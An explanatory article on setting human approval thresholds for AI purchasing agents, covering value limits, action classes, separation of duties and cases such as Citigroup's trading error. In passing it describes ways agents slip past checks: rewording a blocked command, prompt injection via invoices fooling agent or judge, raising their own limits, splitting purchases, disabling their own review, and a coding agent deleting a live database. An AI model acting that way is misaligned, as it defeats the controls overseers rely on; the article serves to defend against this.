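# Human approval thresholds for AI agents: when to ask, how long to wait and what to do without an answer

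## What an approval threshold is

An approval threshold is a condition that, once met, stops an AI agent from acting until a person approves. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending a payment, placing an order or changing a customer's record. Most thresholds in business are sums of money. For example, a company might let its purchasing agent pay small invoices alone but require a manager to approve large ones. The condition can also be that the company has never used the supplier, or that the action is of a kind nobody wants an agent to take without review, such as deleting records.

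### From proposal to action

The agent first proposes an action. For a payment, the proposal is a structured request with an amount, a payee and an invoice number. Separate software compares the request with the company's rules and then runs the action, holds it or refuses it. A held action waits for an approver, a person with authority to allow, change or refuse it. The fact that caused the hold, such as a new payee, is the trigger. When the software refuses an action outright, the reason is often a hard ceiling, a limit above which the ordinary approver cannot allow the action.

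Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the same three outcomes. Users can write "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for the agent's tools. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so the stricter rule takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if an ask rule covers a whole family of commands, the agent must still ask before running any of them, even if a narrower rule allows that particular command.

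The check has to be outside the agent because a language model can misread an instruction to ask before large payments, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in an invoice. In Claude Code, the program enforces the rules, so written instructions affect what the model tries to do but can't change what the program permits. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the same design as a general pattern in agent systems. This separation also lets a company change or audit its policy without changing the model.

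An outside rule still stops only the actions it matches. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, but doesn't block the same command written as "git -C . push". Similarly, a limit on bank transfers doesn't restrict what the agent spends on a company card.

An approval also has to cover the action the agent actually takes. Microsoft (2026) describes a sequence in which the agent declares its plan, a person or system approves it, software checks each action as the agent carries it out, and a last step confirms that the actions matched the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, the company's settings determine whether the software denies the action, allows it with an alert, or only logs it. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a standards body for banks, is stricter. In its example, an agent is about to approve a $125,000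 payment to a vendor. Before any money moves, the agent must state the payment it intends to make and show that it is entitled to make it. Software then checks the payment against the company's policy, and a high-stakes payment also needs a person's approval. If any of these steps is missing, the payment does not go through.

Commercial products differ mostly in what they let the approver do. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a plain confirmation and also a mode called return of control, which lets the person change the details or add information before anything runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the approver approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Editing is useful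 in purchasing, where it is often best to correct a wrong order. Otherwise, the products work in much the same way. The agent pauses, a person sees structured information about the proposed action, and work resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between human approval before every consequential action, review after the agent has acted, and escalation, where the agent runs alone until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. Escalation is the usual form of a threshold, and approval before every action is a threshold set at zero. Review afterwards is not a threshold. It suits drafts that someone can still discard, but it is a poor fit for payments because the money has already been sent.

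### Measure, limit and escalation path

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) divides every threshold into a measure, a limit and an escalation path. The clearest public example comes from the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard that lets AI agents find, buy and manage advertising across platforms. AgenticAdvertising.Org, a trade association, runs it. Its rules for checking purchases against a campaign plan are still experimental in version 3.0, according to AdCP's developer guide.

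Rijo recounts an AdCP example in which an agent working on a $50,000 campaign may spend up to $20,000 per transaction. The agent proposes to buy $25,000 of television advertising. A second program, the governance agent, detects that this exceeds the limit and holds the purchase for a person, who approves it on condition that the seller reports delivery every week instead of once at the end. The measure is the value of a single transaction, the limit is $20,000, and the escalation path leads to the human approver. The system records the approval, the approver's name and the condition.

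A company can also base a threshold on a running total, a change against a plan, or the category of decision. A threshold stated in money, for one transaction or for a total, is called a value limit. Whoever delegates the authority sets the limit, and may set it at zero. Fluency, an advertising technology company, for example, does not let language models execute anything. Conventional software follows the advertiser's spending rules, and campaigns launch only after the advertiser's team approves them.

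The escalation path covers who receives the request, how that person proves their identity, and what happens if they do not answer. AdCP has a field for the role that must decide, commonly "manager", "director", "legal" or "cfo". PubMatic, an advertising platform, requires the approver to enter a one-time passcode. A company can also set up an approver chain, a list of people to ask in turn. If nobody answers by the deadline, the default on silence applies. According to a draft protocol at the IETF, which develops internet standards, an agent without such a rule may exceed its authority, stall without telling anyone, or carry on with a task that has already ended.

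AdCP requires the seller to run its own check before the purchase, using credentials it received in advance, so a buying agent that skips its own company's check still faces the seller's.

### Spending limits before software

Companies set approval thresholds for employees long before they set them for AI agents. A delegation-of-authority policy gives each role a spending ceiling and requires someone more senior to approve anything larger. Governments have also written similar limits into law. In the US, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 let federal officials skip competing quotes on purchases up to a micro-purchase threshold of $2,500. It also created a simplified acquisition threshold of $100,000, the upper limit for using a lighter set of purchasing procedures. *Procurement Reform*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, notes that this replaced a small-purchase limit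 of $25,000.

The lower line was drawn because reformers wanted agencies to make very small purchases directly on a government credit card, without the time and administrative cost of going through the contracting office, as Kelman (2018) recalls in *The rise of the microconsultants*. For a small enough purchase, the time and money spent on checking outweigh the loss it might prevent, and the same calculation underlies every approval threshold for an agent.

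Both thresholds have risen considerably since then. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* puts the micro-purchase threshold at $3,000 in 2006, $3,500 in 2015 and $10,000 in 2020. On October 1, 2025, it rose to $15,000, and the simplified acquisition threshold rose from $250,000 to $350,000, under a rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). These increases were part of the inflation adjustment that the law requires every five years. The earlier increase from $3,500 to $10,000 came from a separate rule and far exceeded inflation between 2015 and 2020, because officials had decided to allow more purchases with less procedure.

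These two lines determine how much procedure a purchase needs, and only indirectly who must approve it. A closer precedent for the agent's threshold is the approval ladder for federal contracts that an agency wants to award without full and open competition. Under *6.304 Approval of the justification*, a section of the same regulation, the contracting officer's certification is normally enough up to $900,000. Above that, and up to $20 million, the agency's advocate for competition or a more senior official must approve the contract and cannot delegate the decision. Contracts above $20 million need approval at a higher level.

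### When the spender is software

These systems were designed for human buyers, who make a limited number of purchases, take some time over each, and mostly work when their managers do. Agents can make many purchases in quick succession, including when no manager is working.

Suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent makes 2,000 payments a week, or 104,000 a year. By the Federal Register's figures, federal agencies made about 562,000 awards a year of $10,000 or less in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The agent's total is nearly a fifth of that, though the comparison is loose because an award is not the same thing as a payment. A manager who could glance at everything a junior buyer ordered could not do the same for this agent, and a threshold that held even a modest share of its payments for approval would create substantial work for reviewers.

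An agent that misreads a supplier's price list can repeat the mistake across a whole batch of orders before anyone has looked at the first payment, whereas an employee would place one bad order and there is a fair chance that someone would notice before the next. The slowness of human buying was an unplanned safeguard. Automated checks can run as fast as an agent spends. AdCP gives a response time of about one to five seconds for its automated check, but the answer takes longer when it depends on a person.

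The approver may also be asleep. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours a week in which an agent can act. A payment that needs approval on Friday night is held until Monday unless the company has someone on call, and the supplier may be waiting for the money.

### Misses, false alarms and catch rate

A threshold can fail in two ways: a miss, where a wrong action goes through without being held, and a false alarm, where a correct action is held. The approver can also cause a loss by approving a wrong payment that the threshold held. The catch rate is the share of wrong held actions that approvers refuse or correct.

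The invented wholesaler's agent makes 2,000 payments a week, of which 10 are wrong. Holding a payment costs $10, made up of $6 for an approver's time and $4 for the delay. The firm loses 60% of the value of each wrong payment that goes out. A careful approver catches 50% of the wrong payments that reach them, and this percentage is the catch rate.

Suppose first that the invented wholesaler has no information about which payments are likely to be wrong. It can hold no payments, a random half, or all of them. The average weekly results are as follows.

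| Invented wholesaler's policy | False alarms | Misses | Wrong payments caught | Wrong payments that go out | Cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | $0 |
| Hold half at random | 995 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | $10,000 |
| Hold everything | 1,990 | 0 | 5 | 5 | $20,000 |

If the firm holds every payment, no wrong payment skips review, but people still approve five wrong ones each week. Catching a wrong payment costs $4,000, whether the firm holds half of its payments or all of them. Random holding is therefore a useful baseline, and a threshold that picks out wrong payments no better than that is only an expensive way of sampling. Whether $4,000 is too much depends on the size of the payments, since catching a wrong payment saves 60% of its value.

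The table also shows why reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the invented wholesaler lowers a value limit to catch a few more wrong payments, it will almost always flag far more correct ones, because correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1. Raising the limit gives approvers fewer false alarms but increases misses. To reduce both kinds of error, the firm needs a measure that better separates wrong payments from correct ones.

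The table probably overstates how well holding every request works, because it uses a 50% catch rate however many requests arrive. People who see a long run of correct requests start to approve without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the catch rate fell to 20% under the full load, the invented wholesaler would still spend $20,000 a week but catch two wrong payments instead of five. It would catch more by holding a random half of the requests for a careful approver.

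## Sorting actions before setting limits

An agent can do a lot of harm without spending money. For example, it can change the account number in a supplier's record, which a payment limit would not stop. A company should therefore list everything its agent can do before it sets any limits, and put each action in one of four classes: run freely, run and notify, hold for approval, or never allow. In the second class, the agent acts at once and a person hears about it, perhaps in time to undo it. In the last class, the software blocks the action and no approver can override the block.

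The first three classes match Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The fourth comes from *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026). Its "approval gate" blocks dangerous actions unconditionally, as Claude Code's deny rules do, and refers any action that no rule covers to a person.

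### Making the list

The list of actions should start from the agent's logins and permissions, because its job description covers only what the company wants it to do. A login that lets an agent read invoices may also let it edit supplier records. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. If an agent doesn't need a permission, removing it takes less work than reviewing its use.

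How finely to divide the list is a matter of judgment. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones become a burden to maintain. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts belong in different classes. For example, "Update a supplier's record" is too coarse because it covers both a delivery note and a bank account.

Any list will miss some actions, and the safest class for those is "hold for approval". Rijo gives the example of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, whose open-source buying agent holds every booking unless someone has turned on automatic approval. At least one marketing product does the opposite and sends out a campaign without review if it matches none of the active approval policies.

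### Choosing a class

An action's class depends on whether the company can reverse it, how much harm it could do, who would bear that harm, and whether the law or a contract requires a person to approve it.

Reversing an action means restoring the earlier situation, which is often harder than pressing an undo button. For example, a company can cancel an order and still owe a fee. Run and notify is a safeguard only if someone reads the notification while there is still time to act. If the agent orders stock on Friday night and the supplier ships it on Saturday, someone who reads the notification on Monday is too late to stop the shipment.

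The size of the harm should be judged by the worst plausible case, including the same mistake repeated across a batch. Combinations also matter because, as Huang and Zhou point out, actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. For example, an agent can harmlessly read one supplier's confidential prices or email another supplier, but if it does both, it could leak the prices to a competitor.

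A company can choose to accept its own losses, but it has less right to accept losses on behalf of a customer, worker or supplier who had no say in the threshold. Those losses may not appear in its accounts, so it could keep a bad threshold for years without noticing. Actions that mainly put others at risk therefore belong in a stricter class than their cost to the company would suggest.

The table applies these tests to six actions of the invented wholesaler's purchasing agent.

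| Invented wholesaler's action | Can the firm reverse it? | Harm from a mistake, and who bears it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare suppliers' prices | Nothing to reverse | A poor recommendation; the firm | Run freely |
| Reorder regular stock from a current supplier | Yes, until the supplier ships | Surplus stock; the firm | Run and notify |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order and a delivery | Rarely, once the money has left | Part or all of the payment; the firm | Hold for approval above a value limit |
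| Change a supplier's bank details | The record, yes; payments already sent, rarely | Every payment until someone notices; the firm and the supplier | Hold for approval every time |
| End a self-employed driver's contract | Only partly | Lost income; the driver | Hold for approval every time |
| Raise its own spending limit | Not reliably | No fixed maximum; the firm | Never allow |

Of the actions here, only payments need a value limit as well as a class. Holding all 2,000 payments for approval would cost the hypothetical wholesaler $20,000 a week, so it has to let the smaller ones go through without it.

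The change of bank details is the easiest action to misjudge. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks the wholesaler to send future payments to a new account. The agent updates the record, and no value limit applies because no money moves. The agent then pays the real supplier's invoices into the fraudster's account. These payments look normal because the amounts are usual and the firm has used the supplier for years, so the firm may discover the fraud only when the real supplier asks about its missing money.

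Approval helps only if the approver checks something the fraudster does not control. An approver who just rereads the email sees the same forgery the agent saw. The usual check is to call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had, so the phone number needs the same protection as the account number. Otherwise, a fraudster could have the agent change the phone number one week and the account number the next.

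### Classes a business may not choose

A company can choose a stricter class than an action needs, but it can't always choose a looser one. If the law requires a person to decide, the company can't use "run freely" or "run and notify". If the law forbids the transaction, as with a payment to a firm under sanctions, the action belongs in "never allow", because a manager's approval doesn't make it legal. A contract can also rule out a class, for example if a bank's terms require two people to authorize large transfers.

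The main European rule about individuals is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention. Most purchasing from companies falls outside Article 22, but ending the self-employed driver's contract might fall within it.

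Adding an approver does not automatically satisfy this rule. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves whatever the agent recommends may not count as human involvement. The law is still developing, and *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), an article from the law firm Covington, notes a growing number of national rulings on automated decisions. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging when people override an AI's decisions. Such a log is useful evidence that reviewers really decide.

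Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a different purpose. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes systems for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness. An ordinary purchasing agent is unlikely to qualify. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

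- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve every action. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so "run and notify" could be enough where someone can step in before harm occurs. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt from this two-person check.

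These duties do not apply yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

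### AdCP's mandatory review flag

The advertising standard AdCP turns legal concerns of this kind into a software rule. Version 3.0, released on April 22, 2026, has a setting called human_review_required. When true, it requires a person to review every decision on a campaign plan, whatever the budget. Rijo reports that it cannot be set to false for plans touching housing, lending, employment or pharmaceutical advertising. AdCP's published code applies the same rule to any plan marked with the policy for Annex III of the AI Act.

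Switching the setting from true to false requires an override record with a written reason of at least 20 characters, an approver's email address and an approval no more than 24 hours old. The time limit prevents someone from reusing an old approval, but the other two requirements are weak. "Client asked for this" is long enough to count as a reason, and an email address doesn't prove that its owner agreed.

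According to AdCP's code comments, the rule exists because Article 22 and Annex III prohibit solely automated decisions affecting individuals. That overstates the law, since Article 22 has exceptions and Annex III only lists high-risk uses, which include targeted job advertisements but not pharmaceutical advertising. AdCP's rule is therefore better understood as a cautious policy than as a legal requirement. It also depends on correct labels, so a housing campaign that nobody marks as one would not trigger the mandatory review.

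### What makes existing agents ask

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 academic papers and 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, as of April 2026. They found that 15 of the 21 systems ask for approval while the agent is working, for six kinds of reasons.

| What prompts the request | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any action | The agent asks every time | Gemini CLI's restricted mode |
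| Leaving a sandbox | Actions inside an isolated workspace run freely, and others wait | Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode |
| Estimated risk | Software rates the action and asks above a set level | Cursor, and a research system called RTBAS |
| A dangerous pattern | The action matches a list of known hazards | Claude Code's blocklist |
| The user's own rules | The user decides which actions to allow, ask about or deny | Copilot CLI |
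| Low confidence | The agent asks when it is unsure | Microsoft Agent Framework |

The sandbox has the clearest benefit. Anthropic reported that it cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. It works well for programming because an agent can do most of the job on a copy of the files. A payment can't be made on a copy, because it has to send money out of the company. The nearest equivalent in purchasing is to let the agent draft orders freely and have it ask only before sending one.

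The most common way to reduce approval requests is an "always allow" button, which Wang and colleagues consider the worst for long-term security. Each click permanently adds to what the agent may do, and only two of the systems supported revoking permissions. In purchasing, a manager who clicks "always allow" for a supplier after a small order may also be approving a very large one next year. Such permissions should therefore have a maximum amount and an end date.

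The survey shows the range of designs better than it shows which ones work. It relies on public documents, and many of the systems it covers are for programming, where mistakes are often easier to reverse than payments.

### Fixed lists and model judges

A company can sort actions with a fixed list or have a second AI model judge each one as it comes up. A fixed list classifies an action the same way every time, and an auditor can read it, but it can't account for context. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to delete all temporary files in a project, which may or may not be safe depending on how the user works. A model can take such details into account and handle actions that nobody thought to list.

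The main objection to a model judge is that an attacker may be able to fool it with the same trick that fools the agent. If a hidden instruction in an invoice causes the agent to pay, it may also cause a judge that reads the invoice to approve the payment. One defense is to give the judge only structured facts, such as the amount, the payee and the order number. Wang and colleagues accept that judges may suit narrow tasks of this kind. But a judge that never sees the invoice will miss warning signs in its text.

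The test results are mixed. RTBAS, which asks a person only about risky actions, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2% less useful. Another research system, AutoPermissions, predicted users' decisions about data access with 85.1% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure when wrong actions are rare. Only 10 of the invented wholesaler's 2,000 weekly payments are wrong, so a judge that approved every payment would be 99.5% accurate without catching any of the wrong ones.

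Wang and colleagues also point out that none of the 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. This is weak evidence that such checks don't work, because it shows only what companies had released by April 2026, and models have improved since.

For payments, the best arrangement is to let the list set the class and allow the judge only to make it stricter. The judge could then hold a payment that the list would let through, but not release one that the list holds. An attacker who fools the judge gains nothing beyond what the list already allowed. However, this judge can only add to the approvers' work, including false alarms if it is overcautious. A company that wants a model to reduce that work has to let it release some payments that the list would hold, and should first measure how many it would release by mistake.

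### Keeping the agent out of its own rules

A limit does not reliably constrain an agent that can raise it. Even an agent with no malicious intent might raise a $5,000 limit because it gets in the way of finishing a task, or because an attacker hid an instruction to do so in a document. Rijo quotes AdCP's documentation, which calls the agent's spending boundary "a human decision, not a technical default".

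An agent could get around a limit without changing the number itself, for example by adding itself to the list of approvers or by marking a new supplier as established so that a stricter rule no longer applies. It could also delete the log of the change. All of these actions belong in "never allow", along with creating new logins and editing the list of classes. Any record that a threshold relies on needs protection too. If the agent's job includes updating such a record, the update should wait for approval.

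Holding changes to the limits for approval is not enough, because even a careful approver at the invented wholesaler catches only half of the wrong requests. That may be acceptable for a single payment, where the loss is at most the amount paid, but a wrongly approved change to the limits would weaken the checks on every later payment. When people need to change limits, they should do so under their own logins, outside the agent's approval queue.

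### Separate identities for requesting, approving and paying

Accountants have long divided the steps of a payment among several people so that no one can both invent a bill and pay it, a practice called separation of duties. Giving one agent access to every system it might need is convenient, but it can accidentally undo that separation. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

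The remedy is to use three identities, each with its own login and permissions. The agent's login can create a payment request but can't approve it or send money. The approver's login can approve the request but can't create one. The third login belongs to a payment service, which sends the money only if the payee, amount and invoice match what the approver saw. An attacker who takes over the agent can fill the queue with false requests but still needs a person to approve one.

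Some products already stop people from approving their own work. Adobe's *Create & manage approval policies* describes a setting that does this for the creators of marketing campaigns. The creator is less obvious when an agent does the work. If an employee tells the agent to order a laptop, the request comes from the agent's login, but the employee is the real requester and should not approve it. The system therefore has to record who gave the instruction.

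The same problem can arise when an approver edits a request. Reducing a quantity is harmless, but an approver who changes the payee has in effect created a new payment and approved it alone. A second person should approve that change.

A second agent is a poor substitute for the human approver, even if it has its own login. If both agents use the same model and read the same forged invoice, they are likely to make the same mistake.

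## Setting transaction-value limits

Most payments are too small to be worth an approver's time. At the invented wholesaler, catching one wrong payment costs $4,000 in holds and saves 60% of that payment's value, so review saves money only on payments above about $6,700.

### The break-even limit

Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, s the share of its value that the company loses if it goes out, d the catch rate, V the amount, and h the cost of holding one payment. If nobody reviews the payment, the company loses p × s × V on average. An approver prevents a fraction d of that loss, so holding the payment is worthwhile when

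p × s × d × V > h

and the smallest payment worth holding is

V = h ÷ (p × s × d)

At the invented wholesaler, 10 of 2,000 payments are wrong, so p is 0.5%. With s = 60%, d = 50% and h = $10, the limit is $10 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about $6,667. Holding a payment costs $10, and it saves an average of $3 on a $2,000 payment and $30 on a $20,000 payment.

| Invented wholesaler's figures | Break-even limit |
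|---|---|
| As above | $6,667 |
| Catch rate falls to 25% | $13,333 |
| Approvers catch every wrong payment | $3,333 |
| Approvers answer at once, so holding costs only $6 | $4,000 |
| 1% of payments are wrong | $3,333 |

If careless approval halves the catch rate, the limit doubles, because each hold then prevents half as much loss for the same $10 and only larger payments justify it. Even with the higher limit, the firm is worse off than before, and it would usually do better to improve the reviewing than to raise the limit.

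Cost-based rules of this kind go back to the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out in papers from 1957 and 1970 when a machine that reads printed characters should set a character aside for separate handling instead of naming it. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine declines when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For a payment, that ratio is h ÷ (s × V). The break-even formula adds the catch rate because the person reviewing the payment can also make mistakes.

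The limit can be approximate, because costs and savings are almost equal near the break-even point. If the invented wholesaler rounds its limit up to $7,000, it loses at most 50 cents on average for each extra payment it releases. Errors in the inputs matter more. A company knows only about the wrong payments it has discovered, so its estimate of p is probably too low and its limit too high. It also needs the error rate for payments near the limit, which may differ from the rate for all payments. And it has to measure the catch rate, because approvers are unlikely to know how many mistakes they miss.

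### Costs the formula leaves out

Approvers sometimes refuse a correct payment, and the company then pays a late fee or annoys a supplier. This cost adds to h. For example, if the invented wholesaler's approvers refused 1 in 100 correct payments and each refusal cost $200, holding a payment would cost about $12 instead of $10, and the limit would rise to about $8,000.

A bigger problem is that a mistake can, in rare cases, cost far more than the payment itself. A small payment to a firm under sanctions can bring a large fine, and an order for the wrong part can stop a production line. The 60% figure is an average over ordinary mistakes, and a year of records may contain no losses this large, so the average may not reflect them at all.

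The formula also ignores risk aversion. It gives the same weight to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million as to a certain loss of $1,000. A large company might reasonably be indifferent between the two, but a small one that could not survive losing $1 million should hold more payments than the formula suggests.

The invented wholesaler's approver misses half of the wrong payments, so reviewing a $500,000 payment prevents an average loss of $750 but leaves another $750. A second approver who caught half of the remaining errors would save another $375 on average, for about $10. A second approver is therefore worthwhile for payments above $13,333, provided that this person checks the payment instead of trusting the first approver. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), 57% of surveyed chief financial officers reported requiring two approvals or a confirming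 call for outgoing payments.

A hard ceiling on each of the agent's payments limits some of the remaining risk. The company has to make any larger payment outside the agent, so a single mistaken payment by the agent can't exceed the ceiling, even if the company's estimates of p and d are badly wrong. The ceiling doesn't limit fines or other knock-on losses, and it doesn't stop a series of smaller payments.

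### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

A human trading mistake shows the value of a limit that nobody at the desk can override. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, which regulates conduct in the UK's financial markets, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares on May 2, 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

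The trader did check the size, but the price feed for the field they looked at was down, so the program multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the real price, which was over $7,000. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

Citigroup's order system had soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss, and hard blocks, which cancelled the order. The mistake produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed only 18 lines at a time. Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator responsible for banks' financial soundness. The trader dismissed the rest with one click, without scrolling down.

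| Citigroup's limit | Level | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole basket, soft | $100 million | Yes | The warning showed no value, because the price data was missing; the trader dismissed it |
| Each stock, soft | $50 million | Yes | The trader dismissed the warnings |
| Each stock, hard | $2 billion or 200 million shares | No | The system cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
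| Whole basket, hard | None in London; $4 billion in New York | No | It would have cancelled the entire basket |

A final confirmation box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls stopped most of the orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

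The soft limit on the basket was less than twice the intended trade, and it had no effect. The hard limit that London lacked was about 69 times the intended trade and would have prevented the incident, because the mistaken basket was 111 times that limit. A hard limit can therefore be high enough that it almost never stops a legitimate transaction and still catch a wrong unit or a wrong field. It won't catch smaller mistakes. If the trader had typed one extra zero and created a $580 million basket, a $4 billion limit would have let it through, so a company also needs a lower limit above which transactions go to a person for approval.

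The person who approves a transaction should not be the one who made the mistake. Citigroup's soft blocks left the trader to check their own work in the middle of the task, when the trader was most confident of it. Software does the same with an agent if it returns a warning and lets the agent continue after confirming. The warning may help the agent correct itself, but it isn't human approval.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion hard limit in London and cut the hard limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The FCA notes that New York had had a limit on the whole basket since 2013.

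### Split purchases and running totals

Each of the 291 orders that passed Citigroup's hard blocks was within the limits for a single stock, but together they came to $196 billion. A limit on each of an agent's transactions likewise doesn't limit its total spending. If the invented wholesaler's agent splits a $20,000 purchase into four payments of $5,000, each is below the $6,667 limit and none goes to an approver.

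The break-even formula gives the wrong answer here because it treats the four payments as separate risks. Reviewing each payment separately would cost $10 and save $7.50 per payment. But if the agent has chosen the wrong supplier, all four payments are wrong, so one review of the whole purchase would cost $10 and save $30.

A purchase can be split without any intent to evade the limit. A supplier may send a separate invoice for each delivery, or an agent may have found that small orders finish sooner. People also split orders. In May 2018, according to the PRA, an exchange rejected a Citigroup order for about 3.5 million shares because it exceeded a €20 million limit on single orders, so staff divided the order in two and resubmitted it. Only the first part reached the closing auction, and staff did not notice until later that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The one-sided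 purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Its internal review concluded that the software should have been able to split the trade itself, and did not object to the splitting.

Small payments can also add up without being part of one purchase. With a $6,667 transaction limit and no other rule, the hypothetical wholesaler's agent could make 2,000 payments just below the limit in a week and spend about $13.3 million without approval. A company can prevent this by also requiring approval when the running total passes a set limit.

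The most direct way to catch split purchases is to limit the total paid to each payee. If the hypothetical wholesaler also applied its $6,667 limit to each supplier's total over seven days, the second $5,000 payment would bring the total to $10,000, and the software would hold it. The first payment would already have gone out, so the approver should see the whole series, not just the latest request. A flat limit would hold up routine payments to a supplier that normally receives $40,000 a week, so the limit for regular suppliers should follow the orders that someone has already approved. The software should also identify payees by bank account and legal owner, because one supplier can appear under several names.

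A limit on total spending per period covers all payees together, so it can catch a mistake that affects many suppliers, such as ordering ten times too much of everything. The break-even formula doesn't give this limit, so the company has to decide how much the agent can spend before a person checks. The period should be rolling, such as the last seven days. If the total resets every Monday, the agent can spend a full week's allowance on Sunday and another the next morning.

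A running total also has to include payments the agent has requested but not yet made. Otherwise, several requests sent at the same moment can each pass a check against the same unspent balance, even if together they exceed it.

### AdCP's campaign budget

A limit based on a plan compares total spending with a budget that a person has approved for a particular purpose. The advertising standard AdCP uses this kind of limit. In an example from its developer guide, a campaign plan has an approved budget of $500,000, and the buying agent reports a purchase of $150,000. The governance agent then checks later purchases against the remaining $350,000. The balance changes only when the buying agent reports the outcome of a purchase, so the governance agent should reserve the money when it checks the purchase.

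In a $50,000 campaign that Rijo recounts from AdCP's documentation, the agent needs a person's approval for any transaction over $20,000 but may move up to $5,000 between sellers without asking. A $25,000 television purchase fits within the plan's total and goes to a person only because it exceeds the transaction limit.

The approver's condition that the seller report delivery every week is useful if the contract lets the advertiser cancel partway. Someone can then see after a week that the advertisements are not running as agreed and cancel the rest. This lowers s, the share of the $25,000 that a bad purchase would waste, without changing V.

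These limits still allow the agent to split a purchase. If it bought the same advertising in two transactions of $12,500, each would be below the transaction limit and together they would fit within the plan. An advertiser that wants to prevent this also needs a limit on total spending per seller.

The $5,000 allowance for moving money raises the same problem, since four moves of $5,000 would shift $20,000. AdCP's *Build a Governance Agent* tells developers to compare actual delivery with the threshold in the plan and to report "budget drift" when delivery exceeds it. Small moves will eventually reach the limit if the software measures drift from the original plan, but not if it measures each move only from the one before. An advertiser can set the allowance to zero, so that every move needs approval, or make it unlimited.

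Two other features protect the budget. Any change to the plan creates a new numbered version, and each check applies to a specific version, so it is clear which budget a purchase was checked against. Sellers also can't see the plan's total by default. A seller who knew how much the agent could spend would have a reason to charge that much.

### The defaults in IAB Tech Lab's buyer agent

IAB Tech Lab's open-source buyer agent is stricter and holds every booking by default. According to the *Bookings API*, the agent allocates the budget and researches what is for sale, then stops in the "awaiting_approval" state until a person has reviewed its recommendations. The reviewer can approve recommendations individually, but the *Ad Buyer Agent* also lists a command that approves them all at once, which carries the same risk as the button that dismissed Citigroup's warnings.

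Each booking request has a field that turns on automatic approval. If a company lets another agent write its booking requests, that agent could switch off its own review, so the company should have separate software set the field.

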